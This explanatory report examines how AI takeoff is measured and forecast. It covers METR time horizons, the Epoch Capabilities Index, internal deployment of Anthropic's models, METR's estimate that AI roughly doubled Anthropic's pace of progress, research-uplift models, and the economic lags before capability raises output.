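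The group's forecasts moved much earlier during 2026. In April, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gave mid-2028 as Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for the automated coder, the easiest milestone. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that the superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed development. They also gave a 35-65 percent chance that top-expert-dominating AI would arrive before 2028. If they are right, the two milestones may be only months apart. Their biggest reason for the change was *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems.

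The 2027 date comes from several methods. Simple extrapolations of trends, such as the quality of AI systems' research judgment or the share of research tasks Anthropic has automated, put the superhuman AI researcher between July 2027 and mid-2028. A simple model by Davidson puts superintelligence about a year away, if software improvements alone can sustain the acceleration. The group's own detailed model gives the earliest date, a median of February 2027.

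That earliest date deserves the least weight. To get it, Lifland and colleagues kept only the simulated histories in which AI was speeding up progress as much as METR estimated. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the model had put the chance of such a speed-up by November at under 4 percent. The forecast therefore relies on unusual runs of a model that had just been badly wrong, and the forecasters had not settled why. The extrapolations don't have this problem, but they assume that recent trends will hold.

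The project previously used METR's time horizon, described below, to forecast when an automated coder would arrive. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) called that method serviceable but hugely flawed, because it is unclear what time horizon an automated coder would have, or even whether any finite one would be enough. The update added forecasts based on how much AI speeds up software engineers and on AI companies' revenue. People therefore use revenue in both kinds of measure, as a stand-in for output when applying Christiano's test and as a clue to capability in these forecasts.

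### Time horizons

METR introduced the 50 percent time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). It is the length of task, in human working time, that a model has a 50 percent chance of completing. A model with a two-hour horizon would be expected to complete half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt each task, and averages the times of those who succeed. Each AI model then attempts each task six times. Finally, METR fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success, *p*, to the human time, *t*. In a common form, it is

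ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = α − β log₂ *t*

where α stands for the model's ability and β for how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The left side is zero when *p* is one half, so the horizon is 2^(α/β). With α = 4.8 and β = 0.6, for example, the horizon is 2⁸ = 256 minutes. The same model would complete 92 percent of 16-minute tasks and 8 percent of 68-hour tasks.

The horizon measures how difficult a task is, which has little to do with how long the AI works. When AI agents succeed, they are typically several times faster than people. A model that solves a thousand one-hour problems does not have a thousand-hour horizon, since anyone could split that work up. The even odds of success apply across tasks, not to each individual task. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always solved about a third, never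 solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

By early 2026 the best models were becoming too capable for METR's tasks to measure reliably. METR estimated a horizon of about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two and a half months later. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, advised against taking the 12-hour estimate literally because its 95 percent confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. In May METR warned that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks.

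On November 20, 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated METR's measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, using a new set of tasks that included much longer ones. Faisal reported in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The length of tasks that AI systems can finish is doubling about every 3.6 months.

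| Period and tasks | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019, January 2026 task set | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023, original task set | 165 days | 4.6-fold |
| Since 2023, January 2026 task set | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| November 2026 update | 3.6 months | 10-fold |

The two middle rows cover much the same history, but METR's (2026) estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell by a fifth when it changed the task set in January. Errors in the estimates of how long tasks take people seem to affect the trend less. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for failed human attempts and for the uncertainty in averages based on only a few people. The doubling time never changed by more than 10 percent, but counting failed human attempts raised the horizons themselves by 28-47 percent, and a plausible systematic error in the human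 times would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. So METR's data are better evidence that horizons double every few months than that a particular model has reached 40 hours.

Both claims apply only to tasks like METR's, which are mostly self-contained software work that a computer can score. The people whose times METR used as the human baseline knew little about the projects, so a two-hour task takes a new hire two hours and might take a colleague who knows the code much less. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields but very different horizons, and expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by factors of hundreds or thousands.

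The November update also tested judgment, and AI did worse. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success, has produced large gains in coding and mathematics because computers can check the answers. It is harder to use for choosing a research direction because it may take months to find out whether the choice was good.

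### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Most tests of AI stop being useful within a few years, because early models score near zero and later ones near 100 percent. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index joins about 50 of them into one scale. It does so with item response theory, the statistical method that lets examiners compare students who sat different papers. The expected score of a model on a benchmark is

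score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *a* is how sharply the benchmark separates stronger models from weaker ones. Epoch finds the values of *C*, *D* and *a* that best fit all the scores at once. No model has to take every test, as long as enough models take overlapping sets.

When *a* is 1, a model whose capability matches a benchmark's difficulty scores 50 percent. One more unit of capability raises the score to 73 percent, a second to 88 and a third to 95. Equal steps on the index therefore correspond to smaller gains on a test as the model approaches a perfect score, and further progress shows up mainly on harder tests.

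Epoch AI reported in September 2026 that the best score had been rising about 14 points a year since September 2024. Claude Fable 5.2 then set a record of 174, according to *The Epoch Brief - November 11, 2026*. The previous record was GPT-6 Astra's 169. At the earlier rate, a five-point gain would take a little over four months.

### What the scales can compare

Davidson and the AI Futures Project define when takeoff begins and ends. METR and Epoch publish ongoing measurements, so anyone using those measurements to time a takeoff must choose the start and end points.

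| Measure | Unit | Takeoff begins | Takeoff ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson | Percentage of cognitive tasks, weighted by 2020 earnings | 20% | 100% |
| AI Futures Project | Calendar dates of milestones | Automated coder | Superintelligence |
| METR's time horizon | Hours of human work | No fixed point | No fixed point |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | Index points | No fixed point | No fixed point |

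The index has no natural zero, so a score twice as high does not mean a model is twice as capable, just as 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C. Epoch originally gave GPT-5 a score of 2.7, then changed the scale and gave the same model 150. A score of 174 is twice 87, but if Epoch subtracted 100 from every score, the same two models would have 74 and −13.

The ratio between two rates of progress on Epoch's index does not depend on the index's scale. If the best score rises by 14 points one year and 28 the next, the rate of progress has doubled, and this would still be true if Epoch added 100 to every score or multiplied them all by three. The comparison does depend on the assumption that scores on every benchmark follow the same S-shaped curve, because a different curve would change the gaps between models. It also depends on the choice of benchmarks. The index began rising faster in 2024, when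 companies introduced models trained to reason step by step. But testers were also introducing many new benchmarks in mathematics, coding and reasoning, where those models excel, so the faster rise may partly reflect the change in tests.

Doubling a model's time horizon doesn't make it twice as capable, even though time horizons have a natural zero and a ten-hour task is twice as long as a five-hour one. If hours measured capability directly, the step from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, from about five hours to 12, would be a bigger advance than all AI progress up to Opus 4.5. Equal multiples may not be equal gains either. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed 228 METR tasks without assuming that every doubling in human time adds the same difficulty for AI. They found that tasks that take people between two and 30 minutes were about equally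 hard for AI. A model could therefore go from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon with much less improvement than it would need to go from 30 minutes to five hours. Nobody knows whether difficulty also levels off, or rises unusually fast, among tasks that take weeks.

Whether AI progress appears to speed up in a given year can depend on the scale used to measure it. Suppose the time horizon doubles every 3.6 months and reaches 40 hours at the end of the year, roughly as in 2026. It was about 4 hours a year earlier and 0.4 hours the year before that. The time horizon therefore grew by 36 hours in the latest year and 3.6 hours in the previous one, so progress measured in hours was ten times as fast. If the Epoch index rose by 14 points in both years, progress measured by the index did not speed up.

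This disagreement is mostly about how to draw the graph. The horizon doubled about 3.3 times in each year, so on a logarithmic scale it rose as steadily as the index. Nguyen and Fithian also calculated an ability score for each model directly from its successes and failures, much as Epoch does. After rescaling, these scores were almost identical to METR's horizons on a logarithmic graph. People who cite the steep curve of hours as evidence of a fast takeoff may therefore be using nearly the same information as people who cite the straight line of the index as evidence of a slow one.

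Changing the axis can't remove every disagreement, however. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared benchmark results with figures from OpenAI and Google on AI's performance in their own research. He estimated from Epoch scores that by September 1, 2026, the best models would have had a horizon of 26.7 hours at 80 percent reliability on METR's tasks. That was 133 times OpenAI's central estimate for its internal work and 177 times Google's, which implies horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes respectively. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend would imply.

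The exact ratios are doubtful because the 26.7-hour figure extrapolates beyond the range where METR trusted its tasks at the time. Real work may also include impossible tasks. If a fifth of the tasks at every length were impossible, even a perfect model could complete at most 80 percent of them, so its 80 percent horizon would not measure its ability. Naam discusses this objection but still thinks forecasters have greatly overestimated what AI can do in practice. Better data could shrink the gap considerably without closing it, because METR's tasks have clear instructions and automatic scoring, and much of a researcher's work has neither. Takeoff could therefore be well advanced as measured by METR's tasks when it had barely started as measured by the companies' own research.

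## Capability inside AI companies before release

AI companies put new models to work in their own research before they sell them. Internal deployment, meaning a developer's use of its own AI system before or without releasing it, is one stage in a sequence that usually goes like this:

1. The company trains a model and saves intermediate versions along the way.
2. Staff start using an early version to write code, run experiments and analyze results. Some of this work goes into the next model.
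3. The company and outside testers measure what the model can do and how it misbehaves.
4. The company releases the model to a few selected customers.
5. The company releases it, or a version with more safeguards, to everyone.

The second and third stages overlap, and some models never get past them. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that in August 2026 Anthropic disclosed an internal system, "Model 2", that it had no plans to release. Testers can measure such a model's capability as soon as it exists, but the model adds little to measured output because national accounts value a company's in-house research mainly at cost.

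The delay before release matters more if the model speeds up research. Take a company that would need eight months to develop its next model without AI, and that uses its current model for three months before releasing it. If the current model doubles the pace of research, the next one is ready after four months, when the public has had the current one for a month. If it triples the pace, the next model is ready in under three months, and the company has a better system in house before outsiders have seen the first. (A large training run takes weeks or months of computer time however fast the staff work, so a real successor would arrive somewhat later.)

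### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic has published enough dates to follow one model, Claude Mythos Preview, through most of these stages. Early signs during training suggested that the model would be unusually capable. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the company therefore held a 24-hour review before letting staff use it widely, which it had never done before. The reviewers wanted some assurance that the model would not damage the company's systems.

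| Date in 2026 | Event | Time since first internal use |
|---|---|---|
| February 24 | Staff begin using an early version | – |
| March | METR tests the model | 1-5 weeks |
| April 7 | Anthropic announces the model and offers it to selected partners | 6 weeks |
| By June 25 | Anthropic publishes details of a successor for wider release | At most 4 months |

Mythos Preview could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help, so Anthropic decided not to offer it generally. In April, Anthropic released it only to organizations that maintain important software, and only for cybersecurity work. METR estimated that the model had a time horizon of at least 16 hours, at the upper end of what METR's tasks could measure. Anthropic later released a new model more widely, in two configurations, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic, 2026).

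At the recent rate, with time horizons doubling every 3.6 months, the horizon grows by a factor of 1.3 in six weeks and slightly more than doubles in four months. In this case, someone who judged AI by what anyone could buy would have been behind by up to about a factor of two.

Anthropic's researchers were already using the model in those first six weeks. In March the company polled 130 of them, and the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as with no AI. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says the true figure was probably somewhat lower, since METR has found that programmers can overestimate how much AI helps them. The same article describes a test in which a model tries to speed up the code that trains a small AI system. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview had made it about 52 times as fast by April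 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. The test leaves a lot of room for improvement, so the result does not mean that real training would speed up 52-fold, but the task resembles much of the work of improving a model.

It's less clear that AI sped up the development of Mythos Preview itself. Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index showed progress accelerating by a factor of 1.86 to 4.3, depending on where the company divided the earlier period from the later one. Anthropic attributed the acceleration to causes other than AI-assisted research. It concluded that the model could not compress two years of progress into one, though with less confidence than for any earlier model. Part of the evidence was a survey of 18 employees, one of whom thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer.

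In its May review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) criticized an earlier survey of this kind for its small sample, framing and coarse questions, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". It also pointed out that AI could greatly accelerate research well before it could replace researchers. METR still agreed that the risk from the models in the report was very low, mainly because of evidence that came out later.

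Unreleased models have also produced mathematical results that outsiders can check. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture, about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning*. On December 2 Anthropic posted a five-page solution to the invariant subspace problem, showing that some bounded linear operator on a separable, infinite-dimensional complex Hilbert space maps no nontrivial closed subspace into itself. An internal model found the argument, according to *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* on the blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras. These proofs are strong evidence of what the companies' private models can do, but little evidence of how much those models speed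 up AI research.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best outside evidence comes from METR, whose staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026. METR published its assessment on November 5. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team was equivalent to about two and a half people working full-time for eleven weeks. They interviewed some 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use its models for free. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

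METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast. On Anthropic's index, progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

Other reasonable ways of analyzing the scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR said this figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make its recent rise look steeper than it was, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'. Many of the tests in the index are also now too easy for the best models.

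Counting unreleased models makes the acceleration clearer. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the newer internal models rule out the explanation that progress jumped once, with Mythos Preview, and otherwise continued at its old pace. The public models alone don't rule that out. Including the internal models also raises the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9, but this increase is small compared with the uncertainty in either number, so the several extra points above the old trend are more informative.

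Progress was already fast during the period METR used for comparison. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates an earlier acceleration, of 90 percent, to April 2024. The two accelerations don't quite apply to the same index, since Epoch's figure covers the best models from any company and METR's covers Anthropic's. If they did, progress would now be about 3.6 times as fast as before 2024.

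It is harder to establish how much of the latest acceleration comes from AI. METR guessed that most of it does, perhaps about 80 percent. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought that factors other than AI had contributed to the first part of the acceleration, in late 2025. AI could not yet contribute very significantly to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own, although researchers reported early signs that it might soon. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year.

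Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not public, and it redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative because, it said, the evidence could help other developers move faster. The people who saw this evidence disagreed or were unsure about how to interpret some of it. METR could publish a number from the index for the doubling itself, but its reasons for attributing about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI remain almost entirely private. That figure is therefore a judgment by people who saw the evidence, and nobody else can test it. METR also disclosed that Anthropic had offered a job to one member of the team, who declined it, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed that member's work.

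### What Anthropic said in August

Anthropic had published its own estimate three months earlier, in its August 2026 risk report, which covered the period to July 15. The company said that AI was making its research significantly faster but had not yet doubled the pace, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026).

METR read a private version of the report that was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below two, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less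 than two".

The public statement was consistent with Anthropic's central estimate, but a reader could not tell from it whether the company meant 1.2 or 1.97. The difference mattered because Anthropic's policy treats a doubling of progress due to AI as an early warning. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the doubling threshold.

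The public learned this on November 5, 16 weeks after the end of the period the report covered. If Anthropic's pace of progress had doubled, it made as much progress in those 16 weeks as it would previously have made in 32.

### From doubled progress to a tenfold research uplift

Research uplift is the factor by which AI assistance multiplies the effective labor of AI researchers. It is usually much larger than the resulting speed-up of AI progress, because progress also depends on computing power. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) used METR's assessment to estimate that uplift at Anthropic might be around tenfold. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence.

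Cotra measures capability by effective compute, as Davidson did. She assumes that training compute kept growing at its old rate, so faster software progress has to account for the entire acceleration. If software used to supply half of the growth, it must now improve three times as fast for total growth to be twice as fast, because one unit from each source becomes three from software and one from compute. If software used to supply two-thirds, the factor is 2.5. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the size of the acceleration and how much of it comes from AI.

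**From software progress to labor.** Cotra assumes that labor and computing power for experiments matter equally, in the sense that

software progress = √(research labor × experiment compute)

and that AI has changed only the labor. Labor then has to increase by the square of the speed-up. A speed-up of 2 requires a fourfold uplift, and a speed-up of 3 requires a ninefold one.

Faster research also uses up the easy ideas faster, so each further improvement takes more work. Growth in staff and computing power used to be enough to keep progress at its old pace. Staff numbers are still growing at about the old rate, so AI has to provide more and more uplift to sustain the new pace. Because the acceleration had already lasted several months, Cotra raised her uplift estimate to perhaps 10, but she called it very uncertain and said the true figure could be substantially higher or lower.

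Cotra uses "tenfold uplift" to mean that each researcher works as if they had ten days for every calendar day, which would accomplish more than having ten times as many researchers. Anthropic's staff informally report an uplift of about 12, close to her figure. But these are again self-reports, which METR found in May to be weak evidence.

Because of the second step, a small change in the measured acceleration changes the answer a lot. The table below applies the first two steps to four of METR's figures, assuming that software previously accounted for half of progress and that AI caused all of the acceleration.

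| METR figure | Speed-up of total progress | Required speed-up of software progress | Required research uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest across analysis choices | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| All developers' models included | 1.4 | 1.8 | 3.2 |
| Main estimate | 1.9 | 2.8 | 7.8 |
| Highest across analysis choices | 2.9 | 4.8 | 23 |

If AI caused only 80 percent of the acceleration in the main estimate, the required uplift falls from 7.8 to about 6, so METR's figures are compatible with tenfold uplift but also with much less.

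### If experiments are the bottleneck

Cotra's second step also assumes that when AI made Anthropic's researchers faster, the company did not give them more computing power for experiments than it otherwise would have. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, thinks this is unlikely. When AI lets researchers try more ideas, computing power to test them becomes more valuable, so the company has a strong incentive to supply it. METR ruled out faster growth in Anthropic's computing power for training, which is separate from its computing power for experiments.

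Tadepalli uses a formula by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ (research labor)^0.55 × (experiment compute)^0.45

If experiment compute stays on its old path, making software progress 2.8 times as fast takes a 6.5-fold research uplift. If the company instead increases experiment compute in proportion to the uplift, the exponents add up to one, and a 2.8-fold uplift is enough. Part of the speedup then comes from the extra compute, and dividing METR's 80 percent in the ratio 55 to 45 attributes 44 percent to AI and 36 percent to compute.

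A company can't always get that much extra compute, because it has to buy more chips or take them from training and paying customers. The harder this is, the less of the acceleration extra compute can explain, and the closer the answer is to Cotra's.

A tighter bottleneck means that AI must have multiplied labor even more to produce the acceleration METR has already measured, or that something else caused it. Bottlenecks alone therefore don't support the claim, which people sometimes make, that research uplift must be small. Suppose labor and compute are such strong complements that unlimited labor could only double software progress while experiment compute stayed on its old path. If software used to supply half of total progress, total progress could then become at most 1.5 times as fast. A speed-up of 1.9 would require more compute, however much AI helped the researchers.

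### If judgment and review are the bottleneck

In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, but Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Some of the code is for cleanup and exploratory tools that nobody would have made time for before. Researchers also do a lot besides write code, and people now struggle to review code as fast as AI produces it.

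How much eight times as much code raises research output depends on the rest of the job. If coding used to take half of a researcher's time, and research output is the square root of the product of code and everything else, then output rises by √8, or about 2.8-fold. If each piece of research instead needs a fixed amount of both, even instant coding can only double output. Researchers would have little use for eight times as much code in the second case, so the first is closer to the truth if they are spending their time sensibly. Coding alone doesn't raise output close to tenfold in either case.

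AI would therefore have to help with judgment as well as coding, and the evidence on that is mixed so far. Anthropic took 129 moments in real research sessions when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, and had its models suggest a next step. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how each session had ended, compared the suggestions with the researcher's choice. It rated Claude Opus 4.5's suggestion better 51 percent of the time and Mythos Preview's 64 percent. In another 127 cases, where the researcher's next move was already strong, it rated the models' suggestions better only about 20 percent of the time. The models may therefore save researchers from some mistakes without being able to replace their judgment.

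Estimates of uplift already differed widely in the spring of 2026. Anthropic's staff put it at about 4. The AI Futures Project reported that Greenblatt's private estimate for AI research labor as a whole was 1.7. It also estimated that the part of coding uplift above 1 was doubling every five months, or every three and a half months based on the staff surveys. If research uplift as a whole grew that fast for the next seven months, Greenblatt's figure would have reached roughly 3 to 4 by November and the staff's 9 to 13.

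Those two ranges are close to the uplift that the competing explanations of METR's result require, which is about threefold if experiment compute grew along with it and about tenfold if it did not. Data on how much compute Anthropic gives its researchers for experiments would help decide between these explanations. METR had planned to check a related figure, how Anthropic divides its compute between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped that part of the assessment midway through.

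## Why released capability takes years to raise output

Customers can start using an AI model the day a company releases it, but world output rises only once they produce more with it. The diffusion lag is the time between a capability becoming available to users and its effect appearing in economy-wide output. Computers are a discouraging precedent for rapid growth from AI. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) quotes the economist Charles Jones's observation that an ordinary desktop has roughly 100 million times the computing power of the best machines of the early 1970s. Yet the American economy kept growing at about 2 percent a year.

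### Firms have to reorganize first

In a steam-powered factory, one central shaft ran through the building and drove the machines. Electric motors could be placed anywhere, but factories had to change their layout to benefit, as the blog survival8 (2026) describes. That took a generation, according to *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2018).

Reorganizing also distorts the productivity figures. Suppose a firm with 100 workers makes 100 units a year, then assigns 10 of them to rewriting its procedures around AI. Output falls to 90 with the same payroll, so measured productivity falls by 10 percent. The ten workers are building something valuable, but it doesn't appear in the firm's accounts. A year later they return to their old jobs, and the new procedures let the firm make 120 units. Measured productivity rises by a third, but part of the rise is a return on the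 earlier, uncounted investment. On a graph, the error in measured productivity dips and then rises, forming a J shape.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues derive the size of the error. In simplified form,

understatement of productivity growth = (*m* − 1) × (*I*/*Y*) × (*g*ᵢ − *g*ₖ)

where *I*/*Y* is measured investment in the technology as a share of output, and *m* is the value of everything the firm builds, counted or not, per dollar of measured investment. The last term is how much faster investment is growing than the installed stock of capital. When investment slows, this term becomes negative and the official figures overstate productivity growth.

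Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* that American investment in AI hardware is now above its 2022 level by 2.1 percent of GDP. If each of those dollars came with another dollar of reorganization that the official figures don't count, and investment were growing 20 percentage points faster than the stock it adds to, those figures would understate productivity growth by about 0.4 percentage points a year. The dollar-for-dollar ratio is a guess, and probably too high, because much of the hardware goes into data centers rather than the firms that have to reorganize.

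Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated that, across all technologies, American productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9 percent higher than the official figures implied. They found that software accounted for a large part of the gap and that AI had only a small effect at that time. Their method infers hidden investment from stock prices, so during an AI bubble it would greatly overstate how much companies had reorganized. Uncounted investment can't hide a takeoff for long, because if output doubled while the official figures showed no growth, uncounted investment would have to be half of everything the economy produced.

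### The tasks that AI can't do

Suppose a lawyer spends ten hours on a case, two of them on drafting. If AI makes the drafting instantaneous and nothing else changes, a case takes eight hours. The lawyer can then finish ten cases in the 80 hours that eight cases used to take, so output per hour rises by 25 percent. Amdahl's law applies here again. If AI does a share *s* of the work instantly, output per hour rises by at most a factor of 1/(1 − *s*).

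This assumes that every case needs drafting and other work in fixed proportions. In practice people use more of whatever becomes cheap, so a lawyer might draft three versions of a contract and spend less time negotiating. Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, allow for this. In their model, machines do a share β of the economy's tasks and people do the rest. Leaving aside other technical progress, output is

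*Y* = [β^(1−ρ) *K*^ρ + (1−β)^(1−ρ) *L*^ρ]^(1/ρ)

where *K* is the quantity of machines, *L* is the quantity of labor and ρ is a negative number. How easily one task can replace another depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ). With an elasticity of one half, for example, making AI work 10 percent cheaper relative to human work leads people to use about 5 percent more of it relative to human work.

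As the supply of machines grows without limit, *K*^ρ shrinks to zero because ρ is negative, leaving only the human term. If *f* is the share of tasks that people still do, output can rise by at most a factor of (1/*f*)^(1/(1−σ)).

| Share of tasks people still do | Fixed proportions (σ = 0) | σ = 1/3 | σ = 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.25-fold | 1.4-fold | 1.6-fold |
| 50% | 2-fold | 2.8-fold | 4-fold |
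| 25% | 4-fold | 8-fold | 16-fold |
| 10% | 10-fold | 32-fold | 100-fold |

These figures are upper limits because they assume unlimited machines and workers who all move to the remaining tasks, but they still show how much automation Christiano's test requires. With an elasticity of one half, output doubles when the share of tasks that people do falls by 29 percent, for example from 50 percent of all tasks to 35. Output doubles in the time that fall takes, whether four years or one.

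The model also helps explain why two centuries of automation haven't made growth explode. Automated goods become so cheap that people spend a smaller share of their income on them, as has happened with food, and a larger share on whatever remains hard to improve. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease. In one simulation by Aghion and colleagues, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year until they do nearly all of them, yet growth stays steady and automated goods make up only about a third of GDP. As long as the elasticity is below one, growth explodes only if machines can do every task.

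Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, fitted a similar model to American data. They estimate that if the set of automated tasks had stayed as it was in 1950, 87 percent of productivity growth up to 2023 would not have happened. If AI continues the historical pattern, growth reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, growth explodes, but not until around 2060. These numbers are preliminary, and they rely on asking ChatGPT which tasks firms automated in which year, a step Jones and Tonetti call heroic.

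In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) argues that the bottlenecks that delay output growth may speed up the risks from AI, since an attacker needs to break only one essential link, such as the financial system.

### Regulation, equipment and running costs

In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) review the main reasons growth might not accelerate. They call growth "explosive" if world output exceeds its previous peak by more than 30 percent in a single year.

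Governments could restrict large training runs, use copyright law to keep data from developers, or require human supervision in courtrooms and hospitals. A supervision rule would limit output even where AI could do the whole job. If the law reserved 5 percent of all work for people, and tasks had to be done in fixed proportions, output could rise at most 20-fold. Erdil and Besiroglu doubt that regulation would hold for decades when the rewards from automation are so large. Britain banned the export of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers during the Industrial Revolution, but smugglers undermined the bans, and Parliament had repealed them by the 1840s. This is better evidence that restrictions eventually fail than that they cause no delay, since the bans lasted several decades and AI models improve every few months.

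Equipment takes time to build. China has sustained growth of about 10 percent a year and reached about 15 percent in its best years. For explosive growth, the whole world would have to grow twice as fast as China did in those best years, and doubling world output in four years would require 18.9 percent a year. Erdil and Besiroglu don't think such growth is out of reach, partly because AI could help build the equipment. So far, construction is easier to see in the economic data than the use of AI. Lichtenberg reports that data centers have raised American construction employment by 319,000 jobs relative to its trend, and describes AI as looking more like an investment boom than a productivity revolution.

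Running AI also costs money, and the cost matters more when AI has to replace whole workers. In one of Erdil and Besiroglu's models, AI workers multiply fast enough for explosive growth if the computing power for each costs at most

$150,000 × *s*^(10/7)

where *s* is the share of output that the economy invests. If the economy invests 20 percent, the limit is about $15,000. That is almost exactly their estimate of the cost at 2023 prices, assuming that AI needs as much computation as a middling estimate for the human brain. If it needs ten times as much, the cost is $150,000, and the economy would have to invest everything it produced. Hardware prices were halving every two and a half years, so a tenfold fall would take a little over eight. Cost could therefore delay growth by years without preventing it, and better software would shorten the delay.

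### How far adoption had got in 2026

Surveys of AI use give very different answers because they ask different people different things. The Census Bureau asks American businesses whether they used AI in the past two weeks. Until November 2025 it asked only about use in "producing goods or services". According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), it now asks about "any business function", so drafting emails counts too. Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asks employees how often they use AI in their own jobs. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,719 people at organizations of all sizes, about a third of them from companies with over $1 billion in revenue. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States,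 Britain, Germany and Australia.

| Source of the figure | What it counts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau, in Lichtenberg | US business establishments that used AI in any function in the past two weeks | 25% |
| Gallup, August | US employees who use AI daily | 16% |
| Gallup, August | US employees who use AI at least a few times a year | 53% |
| Yotzov and colleagues | Firms that actively use AI | 69% |
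| Tinkoff and colleagues, May-June | Respondents whose organizations regularly use AI in at least one function | Nearly 90% |
| Tinkoff and colleagues, May-June | Respondents who attribute any operating profit to AI | 37% |

Some of the gap between 25 and 90 percent comes from company size, because the Census figure counts a corner shop and a bank equally. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, which uses Census data from the winter of 2025-26, puts adoption at 18 percent of firms but 32 percent when weighted by employment. Most adopters used AI in three or fewer business functions.

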